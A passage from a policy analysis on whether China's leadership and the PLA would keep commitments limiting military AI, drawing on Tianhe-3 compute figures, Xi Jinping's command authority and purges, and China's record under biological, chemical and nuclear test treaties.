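Nobody outside China knows whose job runs first when the army and a drug company want the same processors. Of the Guangzhou center's four founders, only the military university answers to the Central Military Commission. A council with members from the university and the Tianjin city government has overseen the Tianjin center. The university also has influence because it designed the machines and the centers need its engineers to maintain them. Still, a five-week run on all of Tianhe-3 would displace thousands of civilian users, and some would probably complain. By comparison, the steel simulation used at most 8,192 nodes, about 7 percent of the machine.

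A State Council rule requiring owners to register large computers could cover the national centers, but not the computers on the university's own campus. Even at the centers, a hardware register would not show what the army was running. Finding that out would require reading the job records, and those for military jobs are presumably secret.

Tianhe-3 could also be left out of a register because of the unit used. A register of advanced AI chips might omit all 110,000 of the machine's MT-3000s, since each is about 30 times slower than an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A register based on total speed would include Tianhe-3 only if the threshold were low enough. In 2023 President Biden ordered American owners to report AI clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, a rule Trump later revoked. Tianhe-3 reaches less than 4 percent of that speed.

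Leaving Tianhe-3 out would do little harm if the cap were 10^27 operations, because the machine could not exceed that before the 2050s. But it could reach 10^25 operations in about three and a half months, so leaving it out would matter a great deal if the cap were set there.

An exemption for all military computers would be much more dangerous than one for only the existing supercomputers. The PLA could order several systems like the Sugon 8000, install them at a military site and train a frontier model there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) could match only about half of the largest known training runs to a computer that might have run them, and those runs were mostly for commercial models whose developers wanted publicity.

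## Whether Xi Jinping's authority would make a commitment stick

If China capped training runs, Xi Jinping would be the only person who could refuse the PLA an exemption for its own computers. He leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission and the Central National Security Commission, the latter created by the Party in 2013 to coordinate security policy at home and abroad. The generals, the police minister and the minister of state security are all his subordinates, so he could cancel any of their AI projects on his own authority.

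However, Xi's promise would restrain a laboratory only if he gave the order, officers obeyed it, and he found out when they didn't. The evidence suggests that officers would mostly obey a clear order, but it gives less reason to think that Xi would hear of breaches or give the order at all.

### What the chairman has to approve

Xi has the final word under the chairman responsibility system, which puts the CMC's chairman personally in charge of all its work. The system has been in China's constitution since 1982. Under Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the career generals who served as vice chairmen ran much of the army. According to Mulvenon's *The Cult of Xi*, people derisively called this a "vice-chairman responsibility system".

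Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* traces how Xi took that power back, starting with new work rules for the CMC in November 2012. The rules are secret, but an article in a Chinese journal reportedly lists what needs the chairman's approval, including troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets, and the research and development of major weapons. The chairman must also sign every document that the CMC issues in its own name, and the vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

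Xi also abolished the four general departments, which used to stand between the CMC and the rest of the army. *The CMC General Office* (Wuthnow 2017) describes them as power centers that put their own interests ahead of reform. An order from Xi now passes through fewer people who could delay it.

For AI, the most important item on the list is weapons research. A data center large enough to train a frontier model would cost billions of dollars, so a PLA proposal to build one would almost certainly have to go to Xi. The PLA's published AI contracts, which average about $256,000, are too small to go to him. The system therefore gives him much more control over very large training runs than over the many small projects that put AI into drones and command posts.

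### What Hu and Xi knew about three incidents

A leader who must approve every important decision may still not know what his army is doing on a given day. Three incidents, two under Hu Jintao and one under Xi, made foreigners doubt that the chairman knew of the army's actions.

On January 11, 2007, a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. The White House announced the test a week later. China's Defense Ministry dismissed the reports as hearsay, and the Foreign Ministry confirmed the test only on January 23.

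In *Rogue Warriors?*, Mulvenon considered three possibilities: Hu knew nothing about the weapon, he knew about the program but not the date of the test, or he knew the date and misjudged how other countries would react. Mulvenon thought the second most plausible. If Hu had known the date, China's long silence afterward would be hard to explain, because China had a statement ready on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964.

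Others think Hu knew more. Saunders and Lutes (2007), in *China's ASAT Test*, report that some participants in a roundtable at the US National Defense University thought Hu might have approved each test individually. One expert there blamed secrecy for the confusion. The leaders who approved the program and the engineers who ran it may have formed two closed groups with little overlap, so nobody prepared for the foreign reaction.

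Chinese space specialists said the engineers simply tested the weapon when it was ready, according to *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens, 2007). The engineers had probably advised officials that the debris would raise the risk of damage to another satellite by about 1 percent, which an engineer would consider small.

Whatever Hu knew about the anti-satellite test, the army seems to have told the Foreign Ministry nothing. Swaine (2007) reached this conclusion in *Assessing the Meaning of the Chinese ASAT Test*. Interviews in Beijing suggested that the navy had also not told the ministry before sending a nuclear submarine through Japanese waters in 2004, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China’s ASAT Test*. A Chinese diplomat could therefore be sincere but wrong when describing the PLA's restraint on AI.

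Four years after the satellite test, China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made its first test flight a few hours before Hu met US Defense Secretary Robert Gates in Beijing. Hu seemed unaware of the flight when Gates asked about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011). Gates called this a worrying "disconnect", but had no doubt that Hu and the civilian leaders had ultimate authority over the army.

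RANE's *China's Military Comes Into Its Own* (2011) argues instead that Beijing evidently wanted people to notice the test, because photographs of the plane had circulated on Chinese websites for weeks and officials who could have removed them did not. This is good evidence that somebody wanted attention for the plane, but it doesn't show that Hu knew which day it would fly. CNAS analyst Abraham Denmark said in an article carried by the think tank (2011) that Hu was far too busy to follow every weapons test. He added that China, unlike the United States, had no procedure for checking how such events would affect foreign policy.

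In *China's Assertive Behavior*, Swaine thought the chairman probably heard about major weapons programs but was "almost certainly not told beforehand" about individual tests, small patrols or the rules for intercepting foreign ships and aircraft.

Hu was a weaker chairman than Xi, so the 2023 balloon incident is a better test. By then Xi had the new work rules, a national security commission and a system that required units to report upward. In February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. CNN (2023) reported that American officials told Congress they believed neither Xi nor the PLA's senior leaders had known about the flight. *Balloon Crisis Highlighted a Split in China's Leadership, Pentagon Official Says* (Schmitt and Montague, 2023) reports that Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, thought Xi probably knew about the balloon program but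 not this balloon.

China said the balloon was a civilian research airship that had blown off course. Some analysts doubt that Xi was unaware of it. Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore told CNN that Xi wants complete control and would not allow the army such freedom. Wu suggested that Washington might be offering Xi a way to save face so that talks could continue.

That may explain what officials said in February, but it fits poorly with what President Biden told donors at a fundraiser in June. He said that Xi had been very embarrassed and that not knowing what happened was a great embarrassment for dictators, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US President Joe Biden equates China’s Xi Jinping with dictators* (2023). That remark would not have helped Xi save face. The Irish Times' *Biden says dictator Xi not informed about spy balloon by officials* (2023) reported that Biden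 was revealing what American intelligence agencies had learned about the confusion in Beijing. The agencies could have been mistaken, but they probably believed that Xi had not known.

CNN reported two explanations that would also apply to AI. Drew Thompson, also in Singapore, blamed Xi's centralization of power. Lower officials who could watch a mission closely may lack the authority to stop it, or may be unable to judge its political risks. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought the launches had become routine because few countries had objected to earlier ones. Similarly, the United States reportedly watched three attempts fail before the satellite test and did not complain in public.

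In all three incidents, the leader probably knew about the program but perhaps not the event. This distinction matters for AI because limits on developing it mostly concern programs, while limits on using it mostly concern events. A frontier training run takes months and an expensive data center, so Xi would probably know about it, or could find out by asking. But if a drone unit turned off human approval during an exercise because the radio link kept failing, the report might not get past the unit's commander.

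Foreign protests also brought the satellite test and the balloon to the leaders' attention. In 2007 Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, said the protests would ensure that China's top leaders discussed the test. Foreigners are unlikely to protest a change in a drone's software, because they won't see it either.

### What the purges show about obedience

There is no sign that Hu or Xi had forbidden what the army did in any of these cases. These incidents are evidence of poor information and coordination, but they don't show that officers would defy a direct order.

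The army has obeyed orders it disliked. Swaine's examples of the Party's authority include its decisions to shrink the PLA and make it give up its businesses. Jiang ordered the army out of business in 1998, which cost many officers money. But units went on renting out property and selling other services, and Xi had to order an end to that almost two decades later. The army might respond to an AI limit in a similar way, closing the obvious projects and keeping some of the others under a different name.

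The purges are the most dramatic evidence about obedience. The case against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli concerns the chairman responsibility system. The Defense Ministry announced on January 24, 2026 that the two generals were under investigation, and a PLA Daily editorial that day accused them of "seriously trampling on and harming" the system (Snape's translation). In September the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, expelled both from the Party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

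Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, reports that a meeting of the Party's leaders on October 29 confirmed the earlier purges and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had been without a PLA member. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 Party expulsions that day and only two of seven CMC seats filled. Wright (2026), in *China’s Military Purges Accelerate*, describes a New York Times report two weeks later that the purge was continuing under Zhang.

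One reading is that Xi has the army firmly under control. He removed its most senior general, a former close ally, and no open resistance followed. If he can do that, he can surely cancel a laboratory's AI project. Snape also doubts that the empty seats on the CMC do much to slow Xi's orders. The other members had already lost most of their power to constrain him, and he can command operations more directly through the CMC's joint operations center, which he heads.

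The other reading is that Xi keeps purging the army because he doesn't trust it, and that each purge makes its reports less reliable. After the balloon incident, Kahl said, "Xi Jinping does not trust his military." He suspected that Xi's officers made excuses when Xi asked about the balloon, according to The Straits Times' *Balloon crisis shows leadership split in China* (2023). Later that year, the defense minister and the heads of the force that controls China's land-based nuclear missiles disappeared from public view. Wuthnow also read the disappearances as a sign of distrust in *Why Xi Jinping Doesn't Trust His Own Military* (2023).

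If the accusation against Zhang and Liu is true, two of the highest officers in the PLA disregarded Xi's authority despite 13 years of rules meant to protect it. It would also mean they were not deterred when Xi condemned two former vice chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, for weakening the same system. If the accusation is a pretext, the affair shows that Xi can remove anybody, but it is little evidence of whether the army follows his orders. Snape does not guess what Zhang and Liu did, and notes that the Party often tailors its rules to explain a removal.

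A purge could make officers more or less likely to report breaches of a limit on AI. An officer who admits that his unit broke the limit invites an investigation, so he has a reason to keep quiet. But rivals might denounce him, and he would be in far more trouble if an inspector found the breach first. His choice would depend largely on whether anybody was inspecting.

Zhang Shengmin, as Lim points out, is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. His background would be a drawback in a war, but it might help him enforce a ban. In 2018 the CMC sent six teams to check whether units were following the chairman responsibility system, according to Snape. It could send similar teams to AI laboratories, but inspectors who normally look for bribes and disloyalty would need engineers to tell them how much computing power was used to train a model.

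The two readings are compatible. Xi can punish almost anyone in the PLA, but only for things he hears about. The PLA also has fewer experienced people to carry out a complicated order, although newly promoted generals had taken charge of key commands by August, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

### Would Xi give the order?

Xi can make a promise to a foreign president without ordering the PLA to keep it. No published order from Xi limits military AI, and in public he has mostly told the army to build more of it. He may have given other instructions in secret.

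The satellite test shows that a Chinese leader can support a limit abroad and approve the weapon at home. China's defense white papers of 2002 and 2004 called for a treaty to keep weapons out of space. Yet Hu almost certainly approved the anti-satellite program, according to Saunders and Lutes. No such treaty existed, so the test didn't exactly break a promise, and the Foreign Ministry pointed out that it had violated no treaty. China's position on autonomous weapons is similar today. It supports a ban in Geneva while the PLA keeps developing drones.

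Mulvenon found that the white paper published in December 2006, a few weeks before the test, left out the usual passage against weapons in space. Few people noticed this warning. If a future white paper left out human control of weapons, foreign governments should probably ask why.

Lim gives a reason to expect Xi to want more military AI. Like Probasco and her colleagues, he thinks China's leaders hope AI will make up for commanders they don't trust, and he also sees the purges as a response to the same distrust. On this view, Xi can tolerate an almost empty CMC because he expects software to do some of its work, so a cap on frontier models would take away the tool he is counting on.

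The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it relies mainly on two trends that coincided. The PLA was pursuing AI long before Xi removed Zhang Youxia, and it would have many reasons to do so even under a commander he trusted completely. Distrust could also make Xi more cautious. A general with autonomous drones needs fewer soldiers to follow him, so Xi might want strict limits on who can use such weapons. Those limits would protect Xi from his own officers, but they wouldn't necessarily make the weapons less dangerous to other countries.

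If Lim is right, Xi would enforce some limits much more willingly than others. He would give up almost nothing by enforcing the understanding that Scott Bessent described in November, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The CMC's work rules already require the chairman to approve troop operations, so Xi himself would be the human involved. He would give up more by limiting models that draft plans for inexperienced staff officers, and he would have less reason to look for breaches. His conduct after two pledges he made in 2015 is more direct evidence of whether he keeps his word than anything that happened under Hu.

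### After Xi

Xi is 73, and according to Wu, most observers expect him to win a fourth five-year term as Party leader in 2027. He could therefore back a promise he made now into the early 2030s. After the October 2017 Party congress, Mulvenon suggested that the chairman responsibility system could give Xi an extra justification for staying in power.

Xi's successor is supposed to inherit the same authority, but one person has not always led both the Party and the army. From 2002 to 2004 Hu Jintao led the Party while Jiang Zemin still chaired the Central Military Commission. If Hu had promised an American president in 2003 that the PLA would stop doing something, Jiang would have had to give the order. Snape calculates that different people held the two posts for more than a third of the three decades before Xi took over. Xi's rules treat that arrangement as illegitimate, though he could make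 an exception for himself by giving up the Party post and keeping command of the army. His promise would then outlast his leadership of the Party, at least for a while.

A successor could also hold every title and still have less control than Xi. Under Hu, the vice chairmen owed their promotions to Jiang, who remained powerful, and had a lot of autonomy. Xi has not prepared a successor who could avoid this. The expected successor used to join the CMC as a civilian vice chairman to learn about the army, as Xi did in 2010, but its only vice chairman today is a general, Zhang Shengmin. A new leader who needed the generals' support would probably not begin by enforcing an AI limit that they disliked.

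The next chairman could also cancel Xi's order as easily as Xi gave it. If the order was secret, foreign governments might not learn of the cancellation for years. A published Central Military Commission regulation would be somewhat safer, because the new chairman would have to repeal it openly or risk somebody noticing that the army no longer followed it.

Limits on developing AI would probably constrain Xi's successor for longer than limits on using it. If the PLA had obeyed a cap on training for five years, a successor who dropped the cap would still need months to train a larger model, and perhaps years to build the data center first. But he could almost immediately end a commitment to keep a human in charge of the PLA's drones.

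## China's record under the biological, chemical and nuclear test treaties

China has accepted limits on its army's weapons work before. Treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests each forbid things that the PLA or the arms industry could otherwise do in secret, much as a limit on military AI would. To check compliance, international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants and sensors around the world record possible nuclear explosions, but no treaty inspectors visit China's biological laboratories.

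Most public accusations of Chinese cheating come from the US State Department, which reports every year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. The United States is China's rival, and its record as an accuser is mixed. It was right about the Soviet biological weapons program, which Moscow admitted in 1992, and wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. It has also withdrawn from arms control agreements. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* pointed out that the department's 2020 report came out as the Trump administration was quitting the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory. China's arms control white paper, in the version published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that "this certain country" has undermined arms control by withdrawing from agreements.

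### Biological weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The treaty bans members from ever making or keeping germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful purpose, and requires them to destroy any such stocks they already have. A PLA laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a large stockpile with no such use would break the treaty.

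The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations on matters such as their laboratories and past weapons programs. The declarations are a political commitment, not a legal duty, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), and just over 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024. China has sent one every year since 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. A working group set up in 2022 still had compliance and verification on its agenda in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

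The most serious American charge, made in the State Department's April 2025 report, is that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague, cholera, tularemia, ricin and botulinum toxins, and has never mentioned the program in its declarations. If the dates are right, the program continued for several years after China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The Washington Times (2022) reported that an earlier edition of the report said the offensive work ended in 1987.

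That would be a clear case of a Chinese promise failing to stop a weapons program, but the department gives little evidence for the charge. The report names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, and dates their production to before 1972, so it doesn't show what China was doing after 1984. The charge is plausible, since the other large powers have also had such programs, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

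The department also writes that it lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed what was left of the program. China would find it hard to answer that question without admitting that the program existed.

The current concern is research at PLA medical institutes, especially on toxins from marine animals. China leaves this work out of its declarations. Scientists need to study a toxin to find an antidote, so the research alone doesn't show that anyone wants a weapon. The department reflects this uncertainty by writing only that China's activities raise concerns, whereas it finds Russia and North Korea "in violation" of the convention.

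Summaries of these reports often blur the distinction between finding a breach and expressing concern. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, on the 2022 edition, said the department had found China, Russia and North Korea in breach of their biological commitments. The sentence about China that The Washington Times quoted from the same edition referred only to concerns about "activities with dual-use applications".

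China rejects the suspicion. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen (2025), told a UN committee that China was committed to the "comprehensive, balanced and effective implementation" of the convention. But the State Department reported in 2022 that Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet American officials about the subject. China could add the marine toxin research to its next declaration without revealing much, so its omission so far is a modest reason for suspicion.

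### Chemical weapons

China and the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 25, 1997, four days before it entered into force, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the U.S. State Department (2024). Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to the declared sites.

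China declared former chemical weapons factories after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has never declared a past biological weapons program. It may never have had one. But the chemical treaty also provides for inspections, which the biological treaty does not. Inspections give a government a reason to be honest, because an undeclared factory looks much worse if somebody finds it later.

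A civilian ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, manages chemical weapons inspections in China. It houses the national office for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose duties, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, include receiving OPCW inspectors. If China agreed to let foreign inspectors into data centers, it would already have officials who know how to arrange such visits, though a visit to a military site would also need the army's cooperation.

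China also benefits from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions its army left in China in 1945. OPCW inspectors monitor the work. China's State Council Information Office still listed abandoned chemical weapons as an outstanding problem in November 2025. This benefit helps explain why China accepts inspectors under the convention, though it is not evidence about the PLA's conduct. A compute cap would offer China nothing comparable unless American labs had to accept inspections too.

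The main American concern about China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention involves medical drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as relatives of fentanyl. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such drugs into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and well over 100 hostages died. The convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so a laboratory could describe its research on such a drug as police work. In 2021 the convention's members voted to treat spraying these drugs as incompatible with law enforcement.

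In 2022 the State Department could not determine whether China had fully met its obligations, citing Chinese research on these drugs and on toxins. It raised the matter again at the OPCW's conference in November 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry maintains that China has "faithfully fulfilled" its duties. Nobody has publicly produced evidence of a Chinese weapon based on such drugs. The research may well be real, but the case that China has violated the treaty is weak.

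Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a military one. The United States could use this to find out more about China, but no government is publicly known to have ever demanded one. Washington may think its evidence too thin, or it may not want China to ask for the same in return. In 1998 Congress gave the president the power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Beijing would probably bring up that law if Americans objected that China might exempt its army from an AI agreement.

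### The nuclear test ban

On July 29, 1996, China conducted a nuclear test and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. In September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. China has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 listed countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not.

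China has a weaker legal duty under the nuclear test treaty than under the biological and chemical weapons treaties. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), by SWP, an institute that advises the German government, explains that a country that has signed a treaty must not undermine its purpose. China's testing moratorium is an additional political promise.

The treaty's ban is also open to interpretation. Laboratories may blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows, and the United States has done this 34 times since 1992. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five main nuclear powers all interpret the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez object in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the treaty contains no definition and that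 the line between permitted and banned experiments is technically hard to draw.

The treaty organisation in Vienna runs a network of sensors that record shaking in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. It had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities by February 2026, according to its head, Floyd (2026). The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Inspectors can visit the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force.

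China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presents the 30-year testing moratorium as proof of China's restraint and reliability. The claim is well supported for large tests. China had conducted only 45 tests when it stopped, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so it gave up more than they did. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) quotes Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, a nuclear engineer in Hong Kong, as saying that China needs testing "much more than the U.S. does". But China did finish its last series of tests before it stopped.

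### The alleged test of June 2020

American doubts about small Chinese tests go back to 2019, when the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but didn't call this a violation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in 2020 that the department's language on Chinese testing was confusing and that some news reports had misrepresented it. As late as April 2025, the department reported no new issues with the moratorium, though it was still concerned about a lack of transparency.

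On February 6, 2026, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. This was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", or setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of the force reaches the surrounding rock. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

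Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the claim "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. According to SWP, the American moratorium has a clause allowing testing to resume if another country tests. The accusation was therefore useful to anyone in Washington who wanted to resume testing, but it could still be true.

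On February 17, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw added that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a shock of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time, and that there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. The same day, Floyd confirmed that his network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak to determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. His first statement, on February 6, had reported no event consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible, because the network can detect an event without being able to identify its cause.

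NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and tends to produce strong compression waves, while an earthquake's sideways slip produces more shear waves. The signal had strong compression waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test.

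In its August analysis, SWP takes the charge more seriously and regards the second shock as a sign that the cavity collapsed after the explosion. This is reasonable, but the collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, and the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are nearly 60 kilometers apart. Location estimates for such weak signals can be far off, so the shocks may still have come from one place, but the coordinates don't support SWP's explanation.

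SWP's estimate of the explosion's size has a similar weakness, because it assumes that China hid the blast. The State Department puts the explosion at 10 tons if it was not decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity to muffle the shock. Decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a hidden explosion would have been 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that an explosion this large was probably nuclear. But China would be unlikely to dig a cavity for a legal experiment, so the larger figure already presumes an illegal one. Without that assumption, ordinary explosives are enough to explain the shaking. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science that a chemical blast of a few tons could have caused it.

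Small shocks are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) compared the network's recordings for June 21 to 23, 2020 with the signals of known events nearby. He reports 30 events, while the treaty organisation's reviewed bulletin contains only one. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mines and other industry. The alleged test falls in the same hours, but Kitov didn't know its exact time when he wrote, so he did not examine that signal in particular.

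Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. That isn't strong evidence against a test, because one could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. Other images show new tunnels and tall drilling rigs. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz thinks two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for nuclear tests, but SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites. Preparing for a test also wouldn't violate the treaty, which bans only the explosions themselves.

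Both governments could probably do more to settle the matter. The United States has not revealed whether it also has intercepted conversations or radioactive samples. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported that in February no other government had confirmed the American claim, and in October Kimball said that still no one had independently confirmed it. China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. The geophysicist Paul Richards believes the network's data could settle the question, but China has not released them. China also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

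Independent scientists may hesitate to pursue the question in China. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and a US senator (Valerio and McCarthy, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, 2026). His detention began more than a year before the public accusation, and nothing published connects the two. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

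If the test did happen, it would be a reason to doubt a promise from Xi. Digging a cavity to muffle a nuclear explosion takes planning and money, so Xi would probably have known about the program. Rodgers and Bermudez mention a more innocent possibility, that a safety experiment accidentally produced a small nuclear yield. American safety tests did this in the 1950s, one of them with a yield of 500 tons. However, an accident would not explain why China would have dug a cavity to muffle the experiment.

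### How strong are the charges?

| Allegation | Public evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program until the late 1980s | American account with places and agents, but no documents | Plausible, not proven |
| Failure to destroy the remains of that program | None; Washington lacks the information | Unknown |
| Toxin research at PLA institutes for weapons | Research that could also be defensive | Weak |
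| Chemical weapons based on medical drugs | Research, but no known weapon | Weak |
| Nuclear tests or experiments in 2018 | American statements only | Weak |
| Nuclear test on June 22, 2020 | A faint signal that fits an explosion or an earthquake | Possible, not proven |
| Preparations for larger tests | Satellite images of tunnels, shafts and rigs | Construction certain, purpose uncertain |

None of the seven is a proven violation by the PLA, but that is only partly to China's credit, because five of them concern research, small experiments or old programs. These are difficult to investigate even when a government cooperates, and China has mostly not cooperated.

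### Did inspection change China's conduct?

China's record looks best under the chemical treaty, the only one of the three with working inspections. China has declared its old chemical weapons factories and receives inspectors, and the American complaints are relatively mild. But a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads has little need for nerve gas, so keeping the promise required little sacrifice. The inspectors also go mainly to declared sites, while the American concerns are about research that may be happening elsewhere.

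The nuclear test ban is better evidence because it covers both large explosions, which outsiders can easily detect, and small ones, which they can't. Nobody has detected a Chinese test above about 500 tonnes in 30 years, although China had strong reasons to want more data. The United States accuses China of testing below that level, but this is disputed. If the accusation is right, China adapted its testing to what the sensors could detect, and if it is wrong, China may have kept its promise even where it was unlikely to get caught. Either way, the weapons program gave up the large explosions it had relied on for three decades.

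China's halt to nuclear testing is probably the best precedent for a Chinese commitment that restrains the military. It shows that Beijing can make its weapons scientists stop something valuable and keep them from resuming it under several leaders. It is less clear that China stopped because tests could be detected. It might also have stopped to protect its reputation, or because the other nuclear powers had stopped.

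The biological treaty has no inspection system. The State Department has questioned China's compliance since 1993, and the question remains unresolved. Inspectors might have found a weapons program or cleared China of suspicion. Inspection makes it easier to know what a country is doing, but the evidence that checking also improves a country's behavior comes mainly from large nuclear tests, where the checking relied on sensors rather than on-site inspectors.

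### Which treaty would an AI limit resemble?

A cap on training compute would be most like the nuclear test ban. Both restrict a step in developing a technology, and that step gets harder to hide as it gets bigger. A frontier training run needs a huge data center, just as a large nuclear test needs a deep shaft, but a small run could go unnoticed. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear explosion has few innocent explanations, while a data center has many other uses.

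A limit on how the army uses AI would be more like the biological convention in how it could be checked, although the convention bans developing weapons. A vial of toxin is legal in antidote research but illegal in a weapons program. Similarly, targeting software might be allowed only if an officer approves each strike. An inspector could not tell from the software whether an officer would do so in a war. A yearly declaration about human control would probably lead to the same sort of argument as China's biological declarations have.

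The chemical convention is a model for how a compute cap could work if China accepted inspectors. Governments would declare their large data centers, as they now declare chemical plants, and an international body would visit them. The system would still depend on finding undeclared sites, and on governments being willing to use a right to demand challenge inspections.

Negotiators working on AI could also avoid a problem with the nuclear test treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small, although its sensors can identify only those above about 500 tonnes. The Lop Nur dispute is about an explosion below that size. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if Washington insists on testing, the powers could permit very small tests under monitoring, perhaps up to 500 tonnes. A compute cap could likewise be set at a level outsiders can detect. If they could reliably detect training runs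 of 10^27 operations but not of 10^25, a cap at 10^27 would allow more development than one at 10^25 but lead to fewer accusations that nobody could prove.

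## Two leader-level pledges that concerned the army and the spies

China joined or signed the weapons treaties after years of negotiation, before Xi Jinping came to power. The AI understandings of 2026 are closer in form to two promises Xi made beside President Barack Obama at the White House on September 25, 2015. He said his government would not steal trade secrets online and that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several governments claim.

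Neither promise was a treaty, and both depended on what Xi told the PLA. The promise on hacking also concerned the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The PLA seems to have given up most of its hacking for Chinese companies, but the MSS carried on. In the Spratlys, the PLA went on to build three large air bases.

### The wording of the cyber pledge

Both governments published the cyber pledge in almost identical words, which they did not do with the military AI understanding of November 2026. The texts are in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Under the pledge, "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". It covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive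 advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The word "knowingly" gives Beijing a way to disclaim theft by contractors. If an MSS officer buys stolen designs without asking where they came from, Beijing can deny that it knowingly supported the theft. According to CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), the word may have encouraged China to make its hacking easier to deny. Obama also said at a joint news conference with Xi that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

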